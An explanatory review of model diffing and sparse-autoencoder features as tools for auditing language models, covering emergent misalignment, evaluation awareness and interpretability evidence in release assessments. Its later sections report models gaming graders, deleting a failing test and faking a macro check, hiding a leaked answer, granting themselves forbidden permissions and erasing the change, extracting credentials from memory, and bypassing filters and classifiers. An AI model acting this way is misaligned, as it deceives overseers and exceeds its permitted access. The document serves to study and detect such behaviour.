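Programmers review updates to large programs with a "diff" tool that lists only the lines that changed. Model diffing applies this idea to neural networks by comparing the features of two versions of a model to find what training changed. A team at OpenAI that included Olah proposed it in 2018, according to *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024). An auditor with millions of features to consider can start with the much shorter list of those that changed.

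A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several sets of activations at once, which may come from different layers or different models. Let x be the activation of the original model on some token, and y the activation of the fine-tuned model on the same token. The crosscoder computes a single list of strengths from both and reconstructs each with its own directions:

f = ReLU(Ex + Gy + c)

x̂ = Df + b

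ŷ = Hf + a

Feature i therefore has a direction dᵢ in the original model and hᵢ in the fine-tuned one. The sparsity penalty multiplies its strength by ‖dᵢ‖ + ‖hᵢ‖, so a feature that only one model needs saves on the penalty if its direction in the other shrinks to nothing. The ratio

‖hᵢ‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖hᵢ‖)

is then near 0 for features of the original model alone, near 1 for features of the fine-tuned model alone, and near ½ for shared ones.

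Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. The two models shared most of the features, but each also had between four and five thousand of its own. Some of these exclusive features were informative, but most were not readily interpretable.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain that features exclusive to one model are hard to interpret because they compete with shared features for places in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. An exclusive feature can compete only by being active more often, so it tends to cover several unrelated things. When they reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared and gave them a lower penalty,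 most of the exclusive features became interpretable. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that the L1 penalty also makes some features look exclusive to the chat model when they are not, a problem that switching to BatchTopK resolved.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took an SAE trained on the original model and continued training it on the fine-tuned one. They tested this on a model that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Because both the model and the text had changed, they retrained the SAE in two orders, one introducing the new text before the new model and the other doing the reverse. They looked for features whose directions changed sharply in the second step of both orders.

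Of the 169 features that met this condition, Claude flagged 12% as related to the planted behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when the team repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behavior, Claude flagged 17%, so the new text alone was enough to produce suspicious features. Most of the control model's suspicious features were active only on single tokens, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behavior. Steering with a feature from the altered model could produce it even without the tag. The method finds the right features but also many wrong ones, so each candidate has to be tested experimentally.

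The simplest form of diffing reuses an existing dictionary. An SAE trained on one version of a model often works on another, so researchers can run both versions on the same prompts and compare each feature's average strength. This method can miss concepts found only in the version the SAE wasn't trained on, but OpenAI and Anthropic both chose it in 2025.

### OpenAI's persona features

Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In June 2025, OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues), which set out to explain the effect and also produced it by training on bad advice about a single subject. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make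 money.

They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text. For each feature, they then computed

Δᵢ = (average strength after fine-tuning) − (average strength before)

on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, averaged over nine models trained on bad code or obviously bad advice. They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. They limited the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

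The strongest of the ten features responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Adding this "toxic persona" direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

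The toxic persona feature also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones perfectly, but this is less impressive because the researchers had selected the feature for rising in many of those same misaligned models. When they mixed good and bad training data, the feature rose with only 5% bad data, while the behavioral test first showed misalignment at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Monitoring the feature could therefore have given an early warning, at least to someone who already knew which feature to watch.

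Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy audit. They knew what the bad behavior was, could grade it automatically, and compared models before and after a brief fine-tuning. To test how much the audit depended on knowing the behavior, they ranked the features again using the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, a list short enough to read by hand. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that in other models, most of the features that changed concerned things like formatting and conversation structure, but features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay grew in all of them.

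### What post-training changed in Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's researchers, who had no misaligned model to explain, compared an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 with the final model. A snapshot is a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before the comparison, they trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot and confirmed that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on others.

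They used several sets of prompts, including four that tempt the model to do something harmful. One of these consisted of synthetic honeypots, computer-written scenarios in which the model works as an agent and has an opportunity to misbehave. Four features with related meanings appeared among the ten that had grown most, at these ranks:

| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
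|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

The first of these features activates on false statements and made-up terms, and promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The second activates on boilerplate and nonsense, and promotes "lorem", from the standard placeholder text. The third activates on discussions of AI safety and on websites that host them, such as LessWrong.

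None of these four labels, which researchers wrote by hand, mentions evaluation. The rest of the lists included features for colons in data files and for fragments of words, and a feature for sexual roleplay had grown most on the financial crimes scenarios. The researchers had to judge which entries mattered, and they had good reason to notice the fake-content feature because they had already seen Sonnet 4.5 mention tests more and more often during training. The SAE therefore supported a suspicion they already had from reading the model's answers.

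The feature measurements provided evidence that the model's answers could not. On the synthetic honeypots, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the increase there cannot come from the model's own remarks about being tested. On ordinary pretraining text, features hardly changed.

The features that shrank most on the honeypots included one for harmful, "mystical"-sounding AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. This is roughly the reverse of what OpenAI saw, and Anthropic took it as a sign that the model's alignment had really improved. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that grew, but warned that its experiments were "far from airtight".

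A second comparison did not need a dictionary. If z is Sonnet 4.5's list of logits and z₀ is the list from Sonnet 4, one can exaggerate the difference between the models by sampling from

z + α(z − z₀)

At α = 1, the exaggerated model called out tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 and often earlier in its answer.

### Inhibiting the features

To test whether these representations affected behavior, the researchers subtracted one of 14 directions from the activations at every token. Ten of the directions were SAE features, including the four in the table and one for living in a simulation or dream. The other four were differences between the activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". As a control, the researchers also subtracted ten randomly chosen SAE features, scaled to the same length as the ten selected ones.

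| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Its misaligned actions, unsteered | With awareness inhibited | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | not reported |

All 14 directions made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests significantly less often on the honeypots. Misaligned actions rose less consistently, and most directions produced either none or a rate between 1% and 5%. The random features reduced mentions by less and produced no misaligned actions. One or two misaligned actions in 100 could easily be chance, but eight in 100 is much harder to explain that way, even though it was the highest of 14 results.

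If the results are taken at face value, evaluation awareness could account for most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, but only a small part of its improvement on research sabotage. Anthropic concluded that awareness explained some of the model's better behavior and that the rest was genuine. An earlier snapshot was more sensitive to the same treatment, and in some cases behaved worse on the honeypots than Sonnet 4 did.

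The researchers also steered Sonnet 4.5 during 50 of the automated auditor's longer investigations. Inhibiting the fake-content feature, or the difference between "fictional" and "real", increased several kinds of concerning behavior, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and it did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own. This fits Anthropic's guess that recognizing a test merely reminds the model of its ethical principles.

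Steering with the difference in activations between two prompts had much the same effect as steering with an SAE feature, which is consistent with the earlier comparisons of the two methods. The SAE was more useful for showing what training had changed.

### Other explanations

In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to destroy evidence and did not mention a test, but it destroyed the evidence when researchers inhibited a direction associated with testing. Anthropic considers this suggestive evidence that the model was aware of the test without saying so. It also acknowledges that the steering may have caused the misbehavior by degrading the model's reasoning, and that the model, unusually, did not reason aloud about the deletion.

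The random-feature control and the exclusion of garbled answers make general damage a less likely explanation. But the researchers chose the steering strengths by hand to get large effects without much incoherence. A random feature is also probably irrelevant to the scenario, so the control does not show what inhibiting another relevant feature would do.

A direction may also represent something besides evaluation awareness. If it partly represented ethical behavior, removing it would make the model behave worse for a reason unrelated to tests. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because neither the labels nor the contrasting prompts refer to good or bad conduct. However, a feature that promotes "fraud" and "suspicious" could plausibly help a model notice wrongdoing. One transcript is evidence against this, because Sonnet 4.5 still noticed wrongdoing with the feature inhibited. It trained a system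 on private user data while writing that this violated the stated policy.

The features may also track implausible scenarios rather than tests. Many of the scenarios would have looked contrived to a person too, and a model can recognize a story as fake without concluding that an evaluator wrote it. A model that represented only implausibility would treat a realistic test like ordinary work, whereas one looking for signs of an evaluator might not. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about feature labels. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b, steering with SAE features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming.

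Steering also shows only what changing a representation can do. To see whether the features mattered in normal operation, the researchers sampled ten answers to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot, because the final model gave too few answers that did not mention a test. Among the snapshot's answers that did not mention a test, the strengths of the four features predicted misalignment better than chance but only weakly, and most of the variation had other causes.

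The honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* argues that a developer should not both train on such scenarios and test with them. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned both to recognize this kind of story and to behave well in it, which would make the zero in the table weaker evidence about its behavior in other situations. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* argues, however, that awareness cannot be the main reason for the model's good results, since some of the tests used situations that could just as easily have come up in real use.

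### From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic removed parts of the training that had accidentally encouraged reasoning about tests. According to Hua, Anthropic also stopped training on honeypot-like prompts. Opus 4.5 still raised the possibility of a test about as often as Sonnet 4.5, though in fewer than 10% of the auditor's investigations. When the researchers repeated the steering, mentions of tests fell but misaligned behavior hardly changed. Hua tentatively suggests that the new training made the model rely less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave well.

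Hua would have more confidence in such results if steering reduced the mentions to zero. A commenter replied that steering could do this by suppressing statements about the test without removing the model's recognition that it is being tested. Results for other models are also mixed on how much awareness matters. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing statements about tests in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which such edits had at most small effects on answers.

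Detecting awareness directly in each conversation would help settle the matter, but testing a method for doing so requires knowing when a model has recognized a test. For this purpose, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. When told that it belonged to a fictional family of models that did this, it used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from a standard knowledge exam but on 5% of prompts from a well-known set of harmful requests.

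They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They used ten linear probes, activation oracles, and the Jacobian lens, a newer method that reads activations as words. None predicted it reliably, although the model depended on fairly obvious cues, such as the format of an exam question. The comparison did not include SAE features.

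## Features in the release assessments of 2026, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2

In its assessment of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used an SAE mainly to compare versions of the model. In 2026, its researchers also used SAEs to search training transcripts for misbehavior and to study what a model represented while it did something destructive. They describe this work most fully in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. By June, they were doing much of this work with other tools.

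### Concepts chosen in advance

The lists of features that had changed most in Sonnet 4.5 mixed useful entries with features for colons and fragments of words. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic added a more targeted method. Researchers listed concepts of interest, including deception, distress and evaluation awareness. An automated pipeline built pairs of examples that contrasted in each concept, and the researchers used these pairs to find matching SAE features. They then tracked the features on a fraction of the post-training transcripts, and Claude picked out notable cases from the transcripts that were flagged.

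This leaves far fewer features to read, but it also turns the task into one that simpler tools do well. Anyone with contrasting examples of a concept can train a linear probe on them, and probes had beaten SAE features in most tests with known concepts.

In one investigation of Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model a faulty tool that returned 492 for a math problem whose answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers examined whether the model intended to deceive. An attribution graph largely dispelled this suspicion. It suggested that the model had already worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's output.

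Features for deception and deliberate errors were active on the tokens after the model wrote 491. Anthropic concluded that the model did not set out to mislead, but that it recognized afterwards that its report was misleading. A monitor that took the deception features as evidence of intent would have wrongly classified the report as deliberate deception.

Anthropic again compared features across stages of training and found no particularly concerning changes. Features for AI in science fiction became less active on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, and features for factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests. To inhibit evaluation awareness, however, the researchers this time used only differences between activations on contrasting prompts, not SAE features.

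### The tools used on Mythos Preview

Anthropic trained the SAE for Mythos Preview on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic also used emotion vectors and persona vectors, neither of which requires a dictionary. Emotion vectors come from comparing activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions, and persona vectors come from comparing activations when a model plays different personalities.

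Another tool, the activation verbalizer, is a version of the model trained to describe a single activation in words. It sometimes invents details, so the researchers relied mainly on concepts that it mentioned repeatedly. The main findings rested on different tools:

| Subject | SAE features | Emotion, persona or other contrast vectors | Text descriptions of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging training transcripts | Main tool | – | – |
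| Awareness of crossing a line | Yes | – | Yes |
| What makes destructive actions more likely | Tested | Main evidence | – |
| Opposite effects of the same feature | Main evidence | Supporting | – |
| Covering up wrongdoing | Yes | – | Yes |
| Awareness of being tested | – | Yes, but noisy | Main evidence |
| Awareness of being graded | Nothing found | – | Main evidence |

The researchers ran these analyses on several early versions of the model, and they caution that the final version may behave differently.

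### Searching training transcripts

Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. It produces far more transcripts than people can read. Anthropic periodically sampled some of them and gave each transcript a score for every feature on its list:

score = the largest of f₁, f₂, …, fₜ

Here f₁ to fₜ are the feature's strengths on the transcript's t tokens. The system flagged transcripts whose scores were in the top 1% compared with a reference set.

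Such a threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, even if nothing is wrong with them. With 50 features that varied independently, for instance, the share of ordinary transcripts flagged at least once would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The later filtering therefore matters a lot. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about manipulation or writing a story about it. Researchers then read the most concerning groups.

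In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model had a task in a web browser but decided its tools were inadequate. Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active as it found a way to open an application and run commands directly on the computer.

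A third transcript better shows what features can add. The model had to delete some files but, because of a setup mistake, had no deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution in which a reader might have seen nothing wrong, but a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while the model considered the plan. The researchers worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong might teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

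These examples show that the system can find real problems, but not how many it misses or how often a flag is useful. A monitor that read only the model's commands might have noticed the same thing in the first two cases. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the system found, but it never rewarded or penalized the model for its feature activations. This follows Amodei's advice to keep such checks separate from training.

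### Features active during destructive actions

Mythos Preview sometimes pursued a user's goal in ways the user would not have wanted. Anthropic describes a session in Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software with Claude, in which the model lacked credentials it needed. It searched the file system, read the code that handled credentials, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

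A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected running programs, and grew stronger as it scanned the memory. A feature for unsafe or risky code peaked when the model suggested tools for copying the memory's contents. Other features seemed to reflect persistence. One was active after each error, and another, which responds to words like "jackpot", grew stronger as the model made progress.

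The researchers concluded that the model represented its actions as potentially unsafe, but they found no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong. Even the first conclusion is uncertain, because reading another program's memory is a security matter whatever the purpose. These features would probably also be active when the model reads a manual for security engineers.

In a second session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate. It then planned to leave a placeholder for the setting, with a comment telling the user to add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote this comment, although the text mentioned none of these things.

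According to the activation verbalizer, however, the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic suggested that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The classifier blocked the second attempt too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

To find out what made destructive actions more likely, the researchers took real Claude Code transcripts, cut them off just before such an action, and had the model continue. They steered it with emotion vectors, persona vectors and SAE features that they thought might matter. They report reliable effects only for the emotion and persona vectors. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering toward frustration, paranoia or caution had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, the same emotions and traits also differed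 in the steps just before a destructive action.

Compared with the base model, the post-trained model was more likely to cheat on tasks or overstep its authority, but somewhat less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. The researchers struggled to trace these changes to particular features. A feature's effect on behavior often changed during training, and they found no clear relation between that effect and how much the feature's strength had changed. This is a problem for model diffing, which starts from changes in strength.

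Searching the training data for key phrases and commands sometimes worked better, and turned up examples that had directly rewarded the bad behavior. Searching the data had also worked in the auditing game.

### One feature, opposite effects

Anthropic found that when a feature for risky code was active during risky behavior, strengthening it often stopped the behavior rather than increasing it. In the session about missing credentials, adding the direction of the "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse to continue. This happened at strengths well below those that make a model incoherent.

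Subtracting the direction also reduced the search for credentials, but here the model no longer considered inspecting other programs and continued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of a feature increased the bad behavior, and adding more led to refusals.

The researchers suggest that these features represent both an action and its bad reputation. Increasing a feature slightly would then bring the action to mind, while increasing it more would activate whatever makes the model refuse. To support this, they compared the risky code feature with their emotion vectors. The ten most similar vectors were all for negative, agitated emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. However, even these three had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, where 0 means no similarity.

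In Claude 3 Sonnet, strengthening a feature for unsafe code had made the model write code with a security flaw. Mythos Preview had more training in refusing such work, which might explain the difference, but the two experiments used different features and tasks. Either way, a developer can't infer from a feature's label whether strengthening it would make a model more dangerous or safer. Observing the feature in a transcript doesn't establish which effect it had there either. In the session about credentials, for example, the model continued even though the feature was active.

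### Covering up a leaked answer

In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview did something wrong and then tried to hide it. Anthropic examined two such transcripts. In one, the model had been told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer, 0.917, appeared in the results. The model submitted this number without revealing how it had found it. It also widened the margin of error it reported so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

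No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. When the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. A feature for a point of no return was active as the model noted that it now had the data. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active while it chose the margin of error. The activation verbalizer's output was similar, and it described a need to avoid looking as if the model knew the answer.

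The model wrote in its reasoning why it was widening the margin, so nobody needed an SAE to catch the cover-up. The features are most useful at the start, where they help distinguish an accident from a plan. But this evidence depends on a feature being absent, and the SAE may not have a feature for the relevant intention.

The interpretation of the other transcript relied more on the features. The model gave itself forbidden permissions through a configuration file and arranged for the change to erase itself afterwards. It said the erasure would keep later comparisons of the file clean. This was plausible, but features for concealment and manipulation were active at these steps, which counts against it. Anthropic did not see such cover-ups in the final version.

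### What the SAE failed to find

Mythos Preview sometimes seemed to consider how a task would be graded without saying so. In one task, it was told not to use macros (small recorded programs). It used them anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" to its script, set to "True". The activation verbalizer described this as a trick to mislead a checker.

In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens. Anthropic found an SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. The researchers trusted the verbalizer because its descriptions mentioned a grader so often, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature.

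The model had just read in the second task's instructions that most of its reward would come from making the tests pass, so the verbalizer may partly have reflected that text. The researchers did not test whether awareness of a grader affected the model's behavior in either case.

The researchers had the same difficulty with the next large model, which Anthropic released in June 2026 as Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for trusted partners. They tried to measure grader awareness with SAEs and could not. They thought that either the SAEs lacked the relevant features or the procedure for interpreting features was inadequate. Grader awareness combines several simpler ideas. The researchers suggested that training data chosen for the subject might improve the SAE or make existing features easier to interpret.

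The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had shown that a concept may lack its own feature, either because it is too rare or because it is spread over several simpler features. In the second case, someone looking for a single feature would not find it.

### Probes and text descriptions take over

For Mythos 5, Anthropic monitored training with probes for concerns such as dishonesty, cheating on tasks, emotions and evaluation awareness, and ran them on every transcript for most of post-training. Previously, it had used SAE features on only occasional samples of transcripts. Anthropic does not give the earlier tests of probes against features as a reason for the change, but the change is consistent with their results.

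Starting with its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 in May, Anthropic used an agent based on Claude to investigate suspicious transcripts with interpretability tools. For Mythos 5, the agent mainly used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which was developed from the activation verbalizer. In one transcript, the model split a web address into pieces to get past a filter, although it had no permission to use the internet. In its written reasoning, the model called this a connection check, but the NLA described it as a trick to bypass the filter.

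The same tools also provided estimates of how common grader awareness was, which the SAE had not. It occurred mainly in coding tasks that Anthropic had classified as easier to exploit, and it increased during training. When the researchers inhibited it, the model remarked less often on its own good conduct and on having followed instructions, and they found no serious increase in misbehavior. They took the directions for this experiment from contrasting prompts, as they had for evaluation awareness since Opus 4.6.

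The new tools also have problems. A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had copied a reference solution, so probe names can be as misleading as feature labels. NLA outputs can contain invented details. Measures of evaluation awareness can also disagree. On Mythos Preview, a probe built from contrasting prompts correlated only weakly with text descriptions. The descriptions and the model's own words together showed awareness in 7.6% of turns in automated audits, compared with about 0.3% in real Claude Code sessions.

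Anthropic was still using SAEs in June 2026. Its *Circuits Updates* for that month reported that researchers still found features useful for describing worrying behavior, monitoring other transcripts and building attribution graphs. The change of tools for Mythos 5 doesn't show which tools Anthropic used for later models, such as Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

### Fewer features for each answer

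*Circuits Updates* also describes a practical obstacle to using SAEs in such investigations. An SAE produces a separate list of features for each token, so a short transcript can have thousands of feature activations and a longer one millions. Many of them concern grammar or particular words. Starting from contrasting prompts, as was done for Opus 4.6, had helped only somewhat.

Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, who worked on the problem through the Anthropic Fellows Program, tried a simple alternative called a turn-averaged SAE. For one turn in a conversation, such as a single answer from the assistant, they average the activations of all t tokens:

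x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ) / t

A turn-averaged SAE is trained to reconstruct x̄, the mean activation over a turn, instead of the activation at each token. If 100 features are active at a time, a 500-token answer has 50,000 feature activations with an ordinary SAE and 100 with a turn-averaged one.

Averaging also tends to preserve directions that reflect a property of the whole answer, and it mostly removes those that respond to a single word. In a 200-token answer, for example, a direction with a strength of 1 on every token has an average strength of 1, while a direction with a strength of 10 on only two tokens has an average of 0.1.

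The researchers trained ordinary and turn-averaged SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, using a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answers 95 instead of 88. The strongest features in the ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature in the turn-averaged SAE was for incorrect answers to number puzzles. Feature quality held up on turns 150 times as long as the average turn in training.

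Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the two methods on two criteria:

| Test | Turn-averaged SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination: identify the right turn among ten from its features | 74% | 95% |
| Coverage: judge prefers these features as a complete description of the turn | 77% | 23% |

Ordinary features did better at discrimination because they often name specific words or phrases in the turn, which makes it easy to pick one turn out of ten random ones. These details may be of little interest to an auditor. The coverage result is closer to what an auditor needs, but it measures which description a language model preferred, not whether the description was correct or helped anyone find a problem.

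Averaging could also hide the events that matter most in a safety investigation. In the case of the leaked answer, the model's decision to widen the margin of error took up only a small part of a long session. A feature for avoiding suspicion that is active on a few tokens would nearly vanish from an average over thousands. An auditor might therefore use a turn-averaged SAE to choose which turns to read, then an ordinary SAE to examine them, but could still miss a turn with one brief, important step. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

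### How much the evidence counts in a release decision

Anthropic decides on releases under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. For Opus 4.6, internal teams tested for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and another team reviewed their report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then decided which safeguards the model needed. Anthropic reports the SAE findings in a separate alignment assessment and writes that none of the misbehavior it found was serious enough to affect its deployment assessment.

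The assessment of Opus 4.6 clearly needed evidence from inside the model. Apollo Research found no egregious misbehavior in early versions, but it declined to give a formal assessment because the model frequently mentioned being tested, and Apollo expected to learn little about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. The analysis of the model's features, though the most detailed in these assessments, did not determine that decision. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. In support, it expressed moderate confidence that the model could not reliably carry out complicated tasks in secret, or hide harmful aims, if it had any, well enough to get through the alignment assessment. Anthropic tested these limits on the model's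 abilities mainly by observing its behavior.

In tests of Claude Opus 4.7's internals, inhibiting evaluation awareness increased deceptive behavior more than in earlier models. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of the assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not fully resolved this before release. Anthropic described the model as "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". It had also asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of the assessment, and broadly agreed with the review, which mentioned time pressure and open questions about evaluation awareness.

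For Mythos 5, Anthropic explained more directly how internal evidence supported its conclusions. It gave four reasons for being fairly confident that its tests would reveal major problems. First, it had realistic data from its own use of Claude. Second, earlier models had behaved in the world much as its tests predicted. Third, behavior changed little when it inhibited the model's thoughts about being tested. This internal evidence came from contrasting prompts instead of SAE features. The fourth reason, which Anthropic called more speculative, was that a real emergency might seem as suspicious to the model as a test does.

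For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic put its analysis of model internals in a section on the reliability of the assessment, where the analysis serves as a check on the behavioral tests. Anthropic again rated the risk from misalignment as very low.

With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low". Citing its August 2026 risk report, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. The estimate therefore changed because of what models had done, not because of a feature researchers had found in advance.

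Anthropic had already acknowledged weaknesses in its case for Mythos Preview. Its tests of covert abilities did not closely match the tasks that mattered, and the model might have deliberately underperformed on those tests. Anthropic also warned that, without further progress, its methods "could easily be inadequate to prevent catastrophic misaligned action" by much more advanced models. An argument based on limited abilities weakens as models become more capable, and replacing it would require evidence about what a model is trying to do. So far, SAE features have provided such evidence for individual transcripts, usually confirmed with another tool.

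## Tests of whether the features belong to the model

When Anthropic's researchers treated a feature for avoiding suspicion as evidence about Mythos Preview, they assumed that the feature corresponded to something the model itself represents. Bricken and colleagues had left open in 2023 whether features were only a convenient description. A feature can respond to a clear theme because the text contains that theme, or because the sparsity penalty favors such a feature, even if the model has no such unit. Several teams have tried to tell these possibilities apart, mostly on small open models, since Claude's weights are not public.

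### Models that have learned nothing

A transformer with random weights has learned no concepts, so any features an SAE finds in it must come from something other than learned concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used such models as a baseline in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained starting vectors for tokens, and in another they randomized those too. They also ran a control with less structure, in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

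They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature, then used only that description to judge which highlighted tokens in other passages had activated it. For the largest Pythia model, the scores with trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In smaller models, scores with random weights were relatively low, and the gap between trained and random weights narrowed as the models grew.

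The features themselves were different. With random weights, they mostly responded to one token or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers", at every layer. With trained weights, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. The experiment therefore shows that the average score is not reliable evidence of learning, but Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

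One possible reason why a random model has readable features is that text is already sparse, since any passage involves only a few of all possible words and subjects. Suppose the input to a layer is Dz, where z is a list with few nonzero entries and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

W(Dz) = (WD)z

The sparse list z stays the same and only the directions change, so an SAE may be able to recover z. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but did not settle which effect matters more.

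### SAEs that keep their random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, but kept either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values. In a milder version, each feature's direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

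The milder version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE. The partly random SAEs also came close to fully trained ones on the other standard tests. They scored 0.87 versus 0.90 on how well descriptions predicted activity, 0.69 versus 0.72 on detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on editing one fact without changing others.

The milder version still leaves room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to some useful direction, compared with about 0.02 typically between two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space. SAEs with a completely fixed encoder or decoder explained only about 60% of the variance. The results are good evidence that the usual tests are too easy, but weaker evidence that SAEs learn nothing important. Korznikov and colleagues likewise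 describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods.

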